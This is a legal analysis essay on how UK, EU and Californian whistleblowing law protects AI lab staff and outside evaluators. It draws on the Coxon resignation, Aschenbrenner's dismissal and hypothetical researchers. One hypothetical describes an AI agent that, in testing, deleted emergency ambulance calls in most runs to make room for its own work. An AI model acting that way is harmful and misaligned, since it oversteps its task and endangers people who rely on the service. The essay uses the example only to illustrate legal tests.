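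Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public warning in a series of posts on X. He wrote of the two companies, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next evening (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

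Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. According to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, when CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to a second post by Hubinger. There he said that Anthropic's risk report acknowledges the concern but rates the chance of present AI gaining that kind of power as low. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not immediately respond to reporters.

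### Opinion and information

The headline on Mills's article calls Coxon a whistleblower, which is reasonable in ordinary English. But if he had worked in London or Munich, probably neither law would have covered his posts.

Coxon's statements were mostly opinion and prediction, and after *Kilraine* a disclosure in Britain needs specific facts. His statements did include some facts. He wrote that he hears executives "express fear privately", and he told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. What insiders believe can be evidence of danger, which is why passengers would want to know if an airline's mechanics refused to fly on its planes.

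However, the facts must also tend to show that somebody is likely to be endangered. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and he fears systems that nobody has built yet. Hubinger's 10% estimate is also well short of the "more probable than not" that *Kraus* requires.

Under the Directive, the posts would fail at an earlier step. Coxon accused both companies of irresponsibility, but racing a competitor does not breach EU law.

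He may still be right, and he does not seem to have needed protection. There are no reports that Anthropic threatened him. He gave up his equity, but only because he left after four months and none of it vests before six. He would have lost it even if he had said nothing. OpenAI's old agreement was a much bigger threat to free speech, because it put at risk equity that people had already earned.

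Suppose another researcher has just left a developer and wants to warn the public about its new AI agent. She could write the warning in any of these ways.

| Version | What she writes |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast | "The company is racing to build agents it cannot control, and they will get people killed." |
| Test result | "In November the company tried its new agent on a copy of an ambulance dispatch system. In 34 of 50 runs it deleted emergency calls to make room for its own work. Two ambulance services start using it in February, with the same safeguards." |
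| Test result with a breach | The same, followed by: "The company has not assessed the risk of the agent ignoring its instructions, though Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to." |

In London, the forecast is probably too vague to qualify, even though she wrote it because of the test. The test result should easily qualify under the danger ground. The agent misbehaved in 68% of runs, so danger is more probable than not even on the strictest reading of "likely", and it is obvious who could get hurt.

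In a member state that gives only the Directive's minimum protection, the test result alone is probably not enough, because she does not say that the company has broken a rule. The AI Act treats emergency dispatch as a high-risk use, but the duties for high-risk uses do not start until December 2027. The last version should qualify if the model has systemic risk, or if she reasonably thinks it does.

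A former employee who has evidence should therefore include it in the warning. Lawyers and friends may advise her to make only general statements to avoid revealing anything confidential, but in Britain she could lose the Act's protection by following that advice.

### Speaking after leaving

Both laws cover people who have left their jobs. The extended definition of "worker" in *Employment Rights Act 1996, Part IVA* (1996) includes anyone who "works or worked" in the ways it describes. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), a former bank employee said that the bank had refused her a reference because of disclosures she made while she worked there. The Court of Appeal held that the Act covers retaliation after the job has ended. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the disclosure can also come after the job has ended.

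A company can still hurt a former employee, most obviously by cancelling vested equity. The Court of Appeal has allowed claims only for detriments connected with employment, but equity earned by working at the company should meet that test.

Article 4(2) of the Directive covers information that a person acquired in a working relationship that has since ended. If a former colleague tells the researcher about the ambulance test over dinner a month after she leaves, it is not clear that she acquired the information through her old job. The UK Act does not specify how a worker must have learned what she discloses, so she would have a better argument under UK law.

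### Telling the public under the UK Act

For a post on X or an interview with a newspaper, the researcher has to meet the conditions in section 43G or section 43H.

Section 43G requires a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, a requirement she can easily meet if she ran the test herself. It does not protect disclosures made "for purposes of personal gain". It exempts rewards payable under legislation from this rule, but not newspaper fees or book advances. Owning shares in a rival could also raise questions about personal gain. Coxon, who still holds equity in OpenAI, criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. If he had criticised only Anthropic, a hostile lawyer might have asked whether he hoped to profit.

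She then needs one of three reasons for going beyond her employer and the regulators: she fears punishment, no prescribed person covers the subject and she fears that someone will hide or destroy the evidence, or she has already reported much the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.

An exit agreement like OpenAI's would help a former employee prove a fear of punishment only if it threatened people who complained to the company or a regulator. A ban on public criticism still allows those complaints. An earlier report to the company is the easiest reason for going public to prove, because an email can serve as the record.

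Finally, going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal must consider who received the information, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing or likely to happen, and whether the disclosure breaks a duty of confidence that the employer owes to someone else, such as a customer. If she has already reported the matter, the tribunal also looks at what the employer or regulator did about it and whether she followed the company's procedure.

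The choice of audience could easily decide the case. The two ambulance services can cancel the launch, so it would be hard to call a warning to them unreasonable. A post on X might reach millions of people who can't do anything about the danger and a few who want to learn how to disrupt an ambulance service. Misuse is a much bigger problem for the researcher with the bioweapon results, who would need to leave out anything that told readers how to get round the model's safeguards.

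Section 43H does not require any of the three reasons if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The researcher must still believe that her information is substantially true, act reasonably and not disclose it for personal gain. An agent that deletes emergency calls probably meets the test. But the failure must actually be exceptionally serious, and her reasonable belief that it is would not be enough, so a tribunal might hold an honest misjudgement against her. The section also does not protect a disclosure that contains too little information. Although human extinction is as serious as a failure can be, Coxon's posts would still have had to satisfy section 43B first.

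A company could make it much easier for its staff to warn the public with legal protection. Under section 43C(2), a worker who tells an outsider through a procedure that her employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer. If a developer adopted the principles in the 2024 letter and wrote a procedure for going public, a tribunal might judge a post on X by the easier test for disclosures to an employer. An OpenAI employee in London could try a similar argument for a report to California's attorney general, whom the company's policy names. However, the policy recognises that staff have a right to make such a report, which is not quite the same as authorising a procedure for it.

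### Public disclosure under the Directive

Article 15 of the Directive allows public disclosure in two main situations. In the first, the worker has reported to a public authority, whether or not she told her employer first, and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline for feedback, which is normally three months. Telling only the employer is not enough, although it can be under section 43G. If the researcher reported the ambulance test to an authority on 1 December, she might have to wait until March to go public, by which time the agent would already be in use.

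The second situation would let her avoid the wait. It applies if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The article's examples are an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage. She can also go straight to the public if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

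The Directive is more generous than British law in some respects. The breach need only be one that "may" constitute a danger, so a 5% chance of mass death should be enough. The Directive does not separately require the disclosure to be reasonable, and the former employee would not lose protection by accepting a newspaper's fee, since her motives are irrelevant.

But Article 15 only widens the audience for information about a breach. It does not add danger to the list of things that a worker can disclose, though the phrase "imminent or manifest danger" is easy to misread that way because it sounds like the UK's danger ground. Article 15 would not protect a researcher in Munich who knew that an AI agent was about to kill people but also knew that no covered rule forbade its release. She could be protected in Dublin, because Irish law applies similar conditions for going public to its own wider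 list of wrongdoing, which includes danger.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

Developers use two main kinds of clause to keep former staff quiet. A confidentiality clause forbids them to reveal the company's information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even if they reveal none of its information.

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. This applies to employment contracts, exit agreements and settlements. Under Article 24 of the Directive, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights the Directive gives. Neither provision cancels the whole agreement, and the employer can still enforce the same term against any statement that the law does not protect.

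A former employee therefore cannot tell from her contract alone whether it binds her. She has to work out whether what she wants to say is a protected disclosure, which again depends on whether it concerns a danger or a breach. In the table, the researcher has signed both kinds of clause and wants to post her warning on X.

| Version | Great Britain | EU minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | The ban on criticism probably binds her | The ban on criticism probably binds her |
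| Test result | Neither clause binds her if she meets section 43G or 43H | Both clauses probably bind her |
| Test result with a breach | Neither clause binds her if she meets section 43G or 43H | Neither clause binds her if she meets Article 15 |

The forecast in the top row reveals no secrets, so the confidentiality clause doesn't cover it, and it does the company less commercial harm than a leaked test. Oddly, it is also the only version the company can probably suppress in both the UK and the EU, because an opinion is not a protected disclosure. Former employees who have signed a ban on criticism get almost no help from either law if they want to say only that they think their old company is reckless. Hilton and colleagues were right to make such agreements the subject of their first demand, since a promise from the company covers opinions as well.

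A former employee could also challenge such a clause as a penalty. An English court might refuse to enforce the loss of millions of dollars of equity if it found the loss out of all proportion to the company's legitimate interests. But most people would keep quiet rather than go to court.

Section 43J may also have a gap. Staff in London often work for a British subsidiary but receive their equity from the American parent. If the ban on criticism is in an agreement with the parent, the company could argue that the agreement is not "between a worker and his employer". A tribunal might well reject that technical argument, but it would be harder to make under the Directive, which covers "any agreement".

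A void clause can still deter a former employee from speaking out if they do not know it is void. The UK Act has no penalty for writing such a clause. The Directive requires member states to penalise people who hinder or try to hinder reporting, and an agreement that barred staff from contacting the authorities could count as an attempt.

### Lawsuits over the disclosure

A company can also sue without relying on a contract, because English law itself protects confidential information. A former employee who publishes documents might face claims for defamation or breach of copyright too.

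Article 21 of the Directive protects a worker from liability for a disclosure made under the Directive if she had reasonable grounds to believe that it was necessary to reveal a breach. This includes liability under defamation, copyright, secrecy, data protection and trade secrets law. The article also protects her from liability for how she got the information, unless that was a crime in its own right, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

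The word "necessary" limits this considerably for AI workers, whose evidence is often mixed with very valuable secrets. The researcher could publish the number of runs in which the agent deleted calls, but she could hardly claim that publishing the agent's source code was also necessary.

Under Article 21, disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the disclosure meets the Directive's conditions. A worker whose information shows danger but no breach can try to rely on the EU's older directive on trade secrets, which has an exception for revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in the general public interest. Misconduct may cover more than illegal acts, but managers who release a model after an honest disagreement about the risk have not obviously misbehaved. The exception also protects the worker only against a trade-secret claim, not against other kinds of retaliation.

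The UK Act does not give the former employee general immunity. It voids contract terms that bar protected disclosures and lets her claim for detriments. She could argue that a lawsuit against her is itself a detriment, but she would have to rely on the ordinary law to defend the lawsuit.

English confidentiality law is more favourable to a former employee who warns the public than one might expect. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (Court of Appeal, 1984), two technicians who had left a manufacturer of breath-testing machines took internal documents to the Daily Express that cast doubt on the accuracy of a machine the police were using to catch drunk drivers. The court allowed publication because innocent people might be convicted, and it held that the public interest can justify revealing confidential information even if the company has done nothing wrong. An AI evaluator would have very similar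 evidence, namely test results that cast doubt on a system other people rely on.

A company suing for defamation in Britain has to show serious financial loss, and the defendant can rely on truth, honest opinion or publication in the public interest. A former employee could well win, but she would have to argue each defence at trial, while one in the EU can ask the court to dismiss the case because of her disclosure.

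### *Halet v Luxembourg*

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights underlies both laws. It protects freedom of expression and binds the UK and all 27 EU states. The most important recent decision on whistleblowers arose from the LuxLeaks disclosures. Raphaël Halet, who worked in Luxembourg for the accountancy firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly clients' tax returns. The tax arrangements were lawful. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000, but in February 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 12 votes to five that his conviction had violated Article 10.

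The court weighs six things: whether the person had other effective channels, the public interest in the information, whether it is authentic, the harm its disclosure does to the employer, the person's good faith, and how severe the punishment was. It said the public interest can cover lawful but "reprehensible" conduct, and sometimes information that contributes to a serious public debate about whether there is any harm. The case for protection is strongest for illegal acts and weakest for matters of debate.

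*Halet* can therefore protect some people whom the Directive leaves out. The researcher in Munich who publishes the ambulance test without naming a breach could argue that selling the agent despite the result is reprehensible, or at least that the public needs the result to judge for itself. Her information is authentic, and people could die. The company would point to its lost sales and ask why she had not gone to an authority first.

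The Convention binds states, not companies, so she could not sue her former employer under it. She would ask the German courts to take Article 10 into account when deciding whether to enforce the exit agreement, and complain to Strasbourg if they did not. In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to read legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as they can. The Supreme Court used that duty in *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019) to extend whistleblower protection to judges, whom the UK Act had left out. A former employee could likewise ask a tribunal to read "likely" in the danger ground compatibly with the Convention.

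The company's best reply would be that she gave up her right to speak when she signed. The Convention allows people to waive some rights, but only if they do so freely. Somebody who signs to avoid losing millions of dollars she has already earned has a good argument that she did not sign freely.

Article 10 also protects opinions, so Coxon's posts would come within it even though they revealed no documents. It would probably give him strong protection if a government tried to punish him for them, but whether it would override a ban on criticism that he had agreed to with a private company is much less certain. Halet won in Strasbourg more than ten years after he passed on the documents. A former employee with a warning about next February's launch would have to decide what to say long before any court could rule on whether she was free to say it.

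## An employee dismissed after a security warning

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team studying how to keep future AI systems safe. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information, a technology news site, that the company had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information.

In June, Aschenbrenner told an interviewer that he had lost his job largely because of a memo. In it, he had warned colleagues that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and research secrets. After a serious security incident, he also sent the memo to members of the board. OpenAI's human resources department then gave him a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. NDTV quotes him as saying that OpenAI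 made clear when it fired him that the memo was "a major reason". He said the supposed leak was a document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, as OpenAI's staff commonly did.

OpenAI replied that it had not dismissed him for raising concerns internally and with the board. No court seems to have ruled on who is right.

The pattern he describes is common, at least among famous whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) used a random sample from public lists of notable cases. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. These figures may exaggerate the risk of retaliation, because cases where the employer listens to the worker rarely become well known.

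Suppose that in autumn 2026 an employee in London or Munich does what Aschenbrenner says he did, and that her company also warns her and dismisses her, citing a leak.

### Whether weak security qualifies

In London, the danger ground is a poor fit for a memo about stolen weights. If the employee thinks a theft is 60% likely, and that a stolen model would endanger people half the time, the overall chance of danger is 30%, which is too low if *Kraus* applies.

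The criminal-offence ground suits her better, because a spy who breaks into the company's network to copy the weights almost certainly commits a crime. She must reasonably believe that a break-in is more likely than not, but she does not have to predict what the thief would do with the model. If a hacker has already got in, she can say that someone has committed an offence, so she does not have to judge whether one is likely. Aschenbrenner wrote his memo before the security incident, so an employee in his position should add the facts of the incident before sending such a memo to the board.

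The employee in Munich cannot rely on a crime by an outsider, and her best ground is the duty of adequate cybersecurity in Article 55 of the AI Act. She could not have used it in April 2024, before the Act was in force. The employee in London can cite the same duty under the legal-duty ground.

The company could answer that Article 55 protects the model and its physical infrastructure, so it may not cover the theft of research secrets, such as a cheaper way to train models, or of an unreleased model's weights. The company could also dispute what "adequate" security means. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should plan for insiders, outside attackers other than states, and any other attackers they expect. The company could argue that no private business can be expected to keep out a foreign intelligence service. If the company had itself warned politicians about foreign spies, the employee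 could reply that it plainly expected them.

### Telling the board

Under section 43C, a British worker can make a protected disclosure to her employer in any form, including a memo or a conversation, without using a special channel. If she works for the British subsidiary of an American company, she can usually write to the parent's board on the same terms.

British whistleblowing law does not require the company to act on the memo. It also does not generally require employers to have a whistleblowing policy or reply to whistleblowers, according to Legal 500's *What The Government’s Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026). Other laws may require a response in particular cases.

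The Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run a secure reporting channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential. The company must choose an impartial person or department to follow up reports, acknowledge each one within seven days, and tell the whistleblower within three months of that acknowledgement what it has done or plans to do. If the employee in Munich reported on 1 October, the company would have to acknowledge her report by 8 October and reply by 8 January at the latest.

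The Directive protects internal reports made through the channels it describes, and German law also ties protection to reporting to the designated office. A company could therefore argue that a memo sent straight to two directors was not an internal report and so was not protected. She would be safer sending a copy through the official channel, even if she thinks only the board will take the warning seriously.

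The UK government is considering a similar duty to have reporting procedures. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it would apply to private employers with at least 50 employees and to the whole public sector. Employers would have to maintain effective procedures, have a policy explaining them, and take reasonable and proportionate steps to decide whether each disclosure has merit. They would not have to investigate every disclosure formally. A government body might enforce the duty with civil penalties, and smaller employers might get extra time to prepare.

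The government could copy Ireland's rules, which set deadlines and put an impartial person in charge, or the looser rules that the Financial Conduct Authority applies to banks and some other financial firms. It could also issue more detailed guidance instead of creating a new duty. Stephenson Harwood notes that a duty would set clear minimum standards but also cost employers more and leave them less flexibility.

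Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) predicts that such a duty would make only a modest difference, because most large and medium-sized British companies already have a whistleblowing policy. The large AI developers probably have one too. Aschenbrenner got his memo to the board without such a duty, and his complaint was about what happened next. But a formal acknowledgement could help an employee in his position, who may later have to show a tribunal that the company knew about the disclosure on a particular date.

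The threshold of 50 could also leave people out. If it applies to each legal employer separately, a company with thousands of staff in California and 40 in a British subsidiary might have no duty to those 40 under the rule. The Directive has much the same weakness for small offices in the EU.

### Proving why the company acted

The employee in London would bring separate claims about the warning and the dismissal, and the legal tests differ. The minister Kate Dearden (2026) told Parliament in *Public Sector* that the law protects all workers from detriment but only employees from dismissal.

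The formal warning is a detriment. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a detriment is unlawful if the disclosure materially influenced the employer's decision, that is, more than trivially. The employer has to show why it acted. If human resources warned the employee for sending her memo to the board, the employer would struggle to argue that the memo had no influence on the decision.

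The dismissal claim is harder, because the disclosure must be the only or principal reason for the dismissal. Aschenbrenner says the memo was "a major reason", but a company can have two major reasons, and the claim fails if the leak was the more important one.

Her length of service also matters. An employee with less than two years' service, as Aschenbrenner had, must prove that the disclosure was the principal reason for her dismissal. After two years, she only has to produce some evidence of this, and the company must then prove its own reason. If the company fails, the tribunal may accept her explanation but does not have to, as the Court of Appeal held in *Kuzel v Roche Products* (2008). The two-year period is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

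An employer can also argue that it punished an employee's conduct, not her disclosure. In *Bolton School v Evans* (Court of Appeal, 2006), a teacher who thought his school's new computer network was insecure broke into it to prove the point. The court accepted that the school had given him a warning because of the hacking. An AI engineer who copied model weights onto her own laptop to show how easy it was could lose for the same reason. The company could use the alleged leak as a similar defence, but a tribunal would want to know whether other staff had shared such documents with outsiders and kept their jobs.

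She can rebut the employer's stated reason if a manager invented or exaggerated the leak. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), an employee reported that a colleague was breaking the rules on offers to customers. Her manager responded by falsely portraying her as a poor performer, and a second manager, who believed this, dismissed her. The Supreme Court held that the first manager's hidden reason was the real reason for the dismissal.

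Records of an employee's performance can decide such cases. According to the law firm BCLP, *Bibescu v Jenners* shows that solid evidence of poor performance is very important when a tribunal decides the principal reason for a dismissal. A company that started recording an employee's faults only after she sent the memo would be less convincing than one with records of complaints from the year before.

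In Munich, the employee would have to show that she made a protected report and then suffered a detriment. Under Article 21(5) of the Directive, the court must then presume that the company retaliated unless the company proves it had "duly justified grounds". According to the preamble, the company must show that its action was not linked in any way to the report. German law also requires the employee to allege a connection, but not to prove it.

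The table compares the tests on the assumption that her disclosure qualifies. The percentages are only illustrative, because no tribunal measures motives this way.

| Why the company acted | UK claim about a warning | UK claim about a dismissal | EU minimum, either claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% memo, 30% leak | She wins | She wins | She wins |
| 30% memo, 70% leak | She wins | She loses | She probably wins |
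| Entirely the leak, and the company can prove it | She loses | She loses | She loses |
| The evidence does not settle it | She probably wins | She loses if she has short service | She wins |

The second row probably describes many real dismissals. An employee who annoys her managers with a warning may also have broken a minor rule, and the managers may honestly believe that the breach is why they want her to leave. The EU test protects her better, but it could also save the job of someone who leaked valuable secrets, if her managers were partly angry about her report. The UK test lets a company dismiss someone partly in retaliation, as long as a genuine complaint is the larger reason.

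A dismissed employee in Britain can sometimes still use the easier test. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal allowed a chief executive to claim against the two directors behind his dismissal. It treated their conduct as a detriment, so the disclosure only had to have materially influenced it. The tribunal had awarded him about £1.7 million, which the directors were personally liable to pay.

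### What she gets if she wins

An employee in London who acts quickly can ask the tribunal for interim relief before it hears the full case. If she shows a "pretty good chance" of winning, which tribunals treat as a higher standard than "more likely than not", the tribunal can order the company to take her back. If the company refuses, the tribunal can order it to keep paying her until the case is over. She normally keeps the money even if she loses.

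But she must apply within seven days of her dismissal. In that week she has to find a lawyer, collect documents from a company that has just cut off her email, and explain to a judge why model weights matter. Littler Mendelson reports that the government is asking whether to allow 14 days, which would help but would still be short. The ordinary deadline for tribunal claims rose from three months to six in most cases for dismissals and other acts on or after 1 October 2026, according to Osborne Clarke.

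She can claim from her first day at work, and there is no cap on compensation, as the law firm Kingsley Napley notes. This matters a great deal in AI, where shares make up much of people's pay. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data putting the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. A British tribunal can compensate an employee for equity she would have received had she kept her job, but the parties may argue at length about what shares in a private company are worth and how long she would have stayed.

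A tribunal can also award money for injury to feelings, but only for detriments such as the warning, not for the dismissal itself. It can cut compensation by up to 25% if she did not make the disclosure in good faith.

What the company says about her after the dismissal may also support a claim. In *Day v Lewisham & Greenwich NHS Trust*, a doctor complained about public statements his former employer had made about his tribunal case. According to Wrigleys' *Whistleblowers are protected from suffering a detriment after termination of employment* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal made clear that such statements can support a claim. A company may deny a former employee's allegations, as OpenAI did, but it takes a legal risk if it calls her a leaker to journalists because she blew the whistle.

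The Directive requires member states to provide interim relief and full compensation, and to have "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for retaliation, but leaves the details to national law. An employee in Dublin has 21 days to seek interim relief, compared with seven in London. Retaliation is a crime in Ireland, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a fine of €250,000. However, Irish law caps compensation at five years' pay, which may not be "full compensation" for someone who loses a career or a large block of shares.

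Germany relies on fines of up to €500,000 for companies. A business with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in that much in about an hour, so Ganz and Koch suggest setting fines as a share of revenue. They also suggest criminal penalties for the managers responsible. In Britain, a tribunal can order an employer whose conduct was particularly bad to pay the state a penalty of at most £20,000, so almost all of the financial pressure comes from compensation.

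### How often claims succeed

In Britain, few whistleblowing claims succeed at a hearing. The 3% success rate that campaigners often quote is a share of all claims, most of which never reach a hearing, as the barrister Joseph England (2023) explained in *Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing*. In the official figures he examined in October 2023, a third of claims settled through Acas, the government-funded conciliation service. He estimated that about two-thirds settled in some way, assuming that most people who withdrew had reached a deal. About a quarter of the claims that reached trial succeeded, which, combined with the 3% rate, implies that only about 12% of claims reached trial.

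More recent figures look worse. The law firm Halborns reported, using Ministry of Justice data, that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of 2025–26. It attributes this to a growing gap between what employees think whistleblowing is and what the law protects. That may be part of the explanation, but an error or a change in how officials record results seems at least as likely, given such a sudden fall to zero. A 3% success rate would have produced about 16 wins, and the odds against getting none by chance would be millions to one.

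Whistleblowing claims also rose from 2,928 in 2023/24 to 6,842 in 2024/25, according to official totals given by the law firm Linklaters. BCLP's *UK HR Two-Minute Monthly* (2026) reports that the employment tribunals in England and Wales had 68,192 open cases of all kinds by January 2026, almost 50% more than a year earlier. An employee who misses the deadline for interim relief could therefore wait a long time without pay.

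None of these figures measures how many whistleblowers deserved to win. Some claimants add whistleblowing to a weak unfair dismissal case because it removes the cap on compensation, and companies have good reason to settle strong cases. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the government, reports that whistleblowers complained about having to prove why their employers had acted, and about having less money and expertise than those employers. It notes that its participants were mostly people with bad experiences. Comparable figures for the whole EU do not seem to exist, so nobody can yet say whether the Directive's reversed burden of proof leads to more wins.

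### An outside model evaluator

The UK Act excludes volunteers, trustees and the genuinely self-employed, according to CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff. It also generally excludes non-executive directors. In *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council*, the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2025 that the Act also excludes job applicants outside the health service. Few companies build frontier models, so this last gap could be serious. If a developer refuses to hire someone because she reported a rival, she probably has no claim against the developer under the Act.

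Article 4 of the Directive covers all of these people if they learned of the breach through their work. It also protects shareholders, people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation because of her. If Aschenbrenner's case had happened in Munich under the present law, the Directive could cover a colleague who helped him check the memo and a non-executive director who read it and took it to the AI Office. In London, the colleague would be protected only if she had made a disclosure of her own, and the director would probably have no protection.

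Suppose an outside specialist testing a developer's security finds that hundreds of contractors can download a model's weights. She tells the developer, and the developer ends her contract.

In London, her protection depends on how the developer hired her. A freelancer who has to do the work personally is a worker, unless the developer is really a customer of her business. If she works full-time for one developer on its equipment, she is probably a worker. If she has her own company, brings her own tools and tests models for five developers at once, she may know more about the industry's security than any of their employees, but she is probably not a worker.

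Section 43K applies instead if an agency or evaluation company sends her to work for the developer. It treats her as a worker if someone other than her largely sets the terms on which she does the work, and the developer can count as her employer if it helped to set them. An evaluator who works in the developer's office and follows its instructions could therefore claim against the developer, but one who tests the model remotely under her own firm's direction could probably claim only against that firm. If the developer drops the firm and the firm then dismisses her to win the contract back, she can sue the firm but not the developer, even though the developer started the retaliation.

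If the developer treats her as a freelance worker rather than an employee, the loss of her contract counts as a detriment. She then only has to show that her disclosure materially influenced the decision, whereas an employee would have to show that it was the principal reason. But unlike an employee, she cannot apply for interim relief.

The Directive protects the evaluator however the developer hired her. It covers self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also prohibits retaliation against a company that the whistleblower owns or works for, so a developer that cancelled the evaluation firm's contract because of her report would have to justify the decision. This last protection matters because a developer can put pressure on an outside evaluator much more easily through her firm's contracts than through her own job.

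The UK government is considering extending whistleblower protection to more groups. Littler Mendelson reports that it would consider whether people in a group are likely to come across wrongdoing, the public interest in their speaking up, how vulnerable they are to retaliation, and whether they have other ways to report or other protection. The government provisionally thinks that volunteers may not be suitable for inclusion but that some self-employed people have a stronger case.

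Independent evaluators seem to meet these tests very well. They are paid by developers to look for problems, they depend on a handful of customers, and the public has a strong interest in what they find. Ganz and Koch recommend naming them, along with the staff of evaluation firms. Parliament would also need to decide who should be barred from retaliating against them. If it called evaluators "workers" but allowed claims only against an employer, a developer could still punish them by cancelling their firm's contract. The charity Protect argues that extending the law would not be hard, since European law already has wider coverage.

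### The same memo in California

A Californian company dismissed Aschenbrenner. If an employee in San Francisco had written the memo with the London employee, and the company had dismissed both, could the San Francisco employee also have brought a claim in Britain?

The Employment Rights Act contains no rule on how far abroad it applies. In *Lawson v Serco* (2006), the House of Lords held that it normally covers people working in Great Britain when their employer dismisses them. It can also cover people who travel for work but are based in Britain, and a few who live abroad, such as an employee whom a British business has sent overseas to work for it.

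The Supreme Court made the test more flexible in *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012). Ravat lived in Preston and worked in Libya, alternating 28 days there with 28 days at home. His employer, a British company in an American-owned group, paid him in pounds and had told him that British employment law would apply. The court let him claim because his job had a strong enough connection with Britain and its employment law.

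The employee in San Francisco would almost certainly fail this test, because she works there for an American company, even though she wrote a memo with a colleague in London. Regular visits to Britain may not be enough either. In *Fuller v United Healthcare Services* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2014), an American executive who had spent nearly half his working time in Britain could not bring his whistleblowing claim there. Her chances would be much better if the company had moved her to London on a long secondment before it dismissed her.

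If the employee in London has a manager in San Francisco, she can still claim against the British subsidiary that employs her, but she may not be able to use *Osipov* to claim against the manager personally. In *Foreign and Commonwealth Office v Bamieh* (2019), the Court of Appeal rejected claims by a British prosecutor against individual colleagues who had worked with her in Kosovo, because their relationship with her there was not closely enough connected with Britain.

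The Directive would not normally help the Californian either, unless she had an EU employment contract. She would have to rely on American law, which has improved since 2024. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The law also protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a violation of it to the state or to a manager with authority over them. A safety researcher who knew that her employer was ignoring its security plan could probably use this protection, but a salesperson with the same evidence might not qualify.

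The Californian could find causation easier to prove than her co-author in London. Under SB 53 she only has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the memo was a major reason but not the main one, she could win her case while her co-author lost the claim for unfair dismissal.
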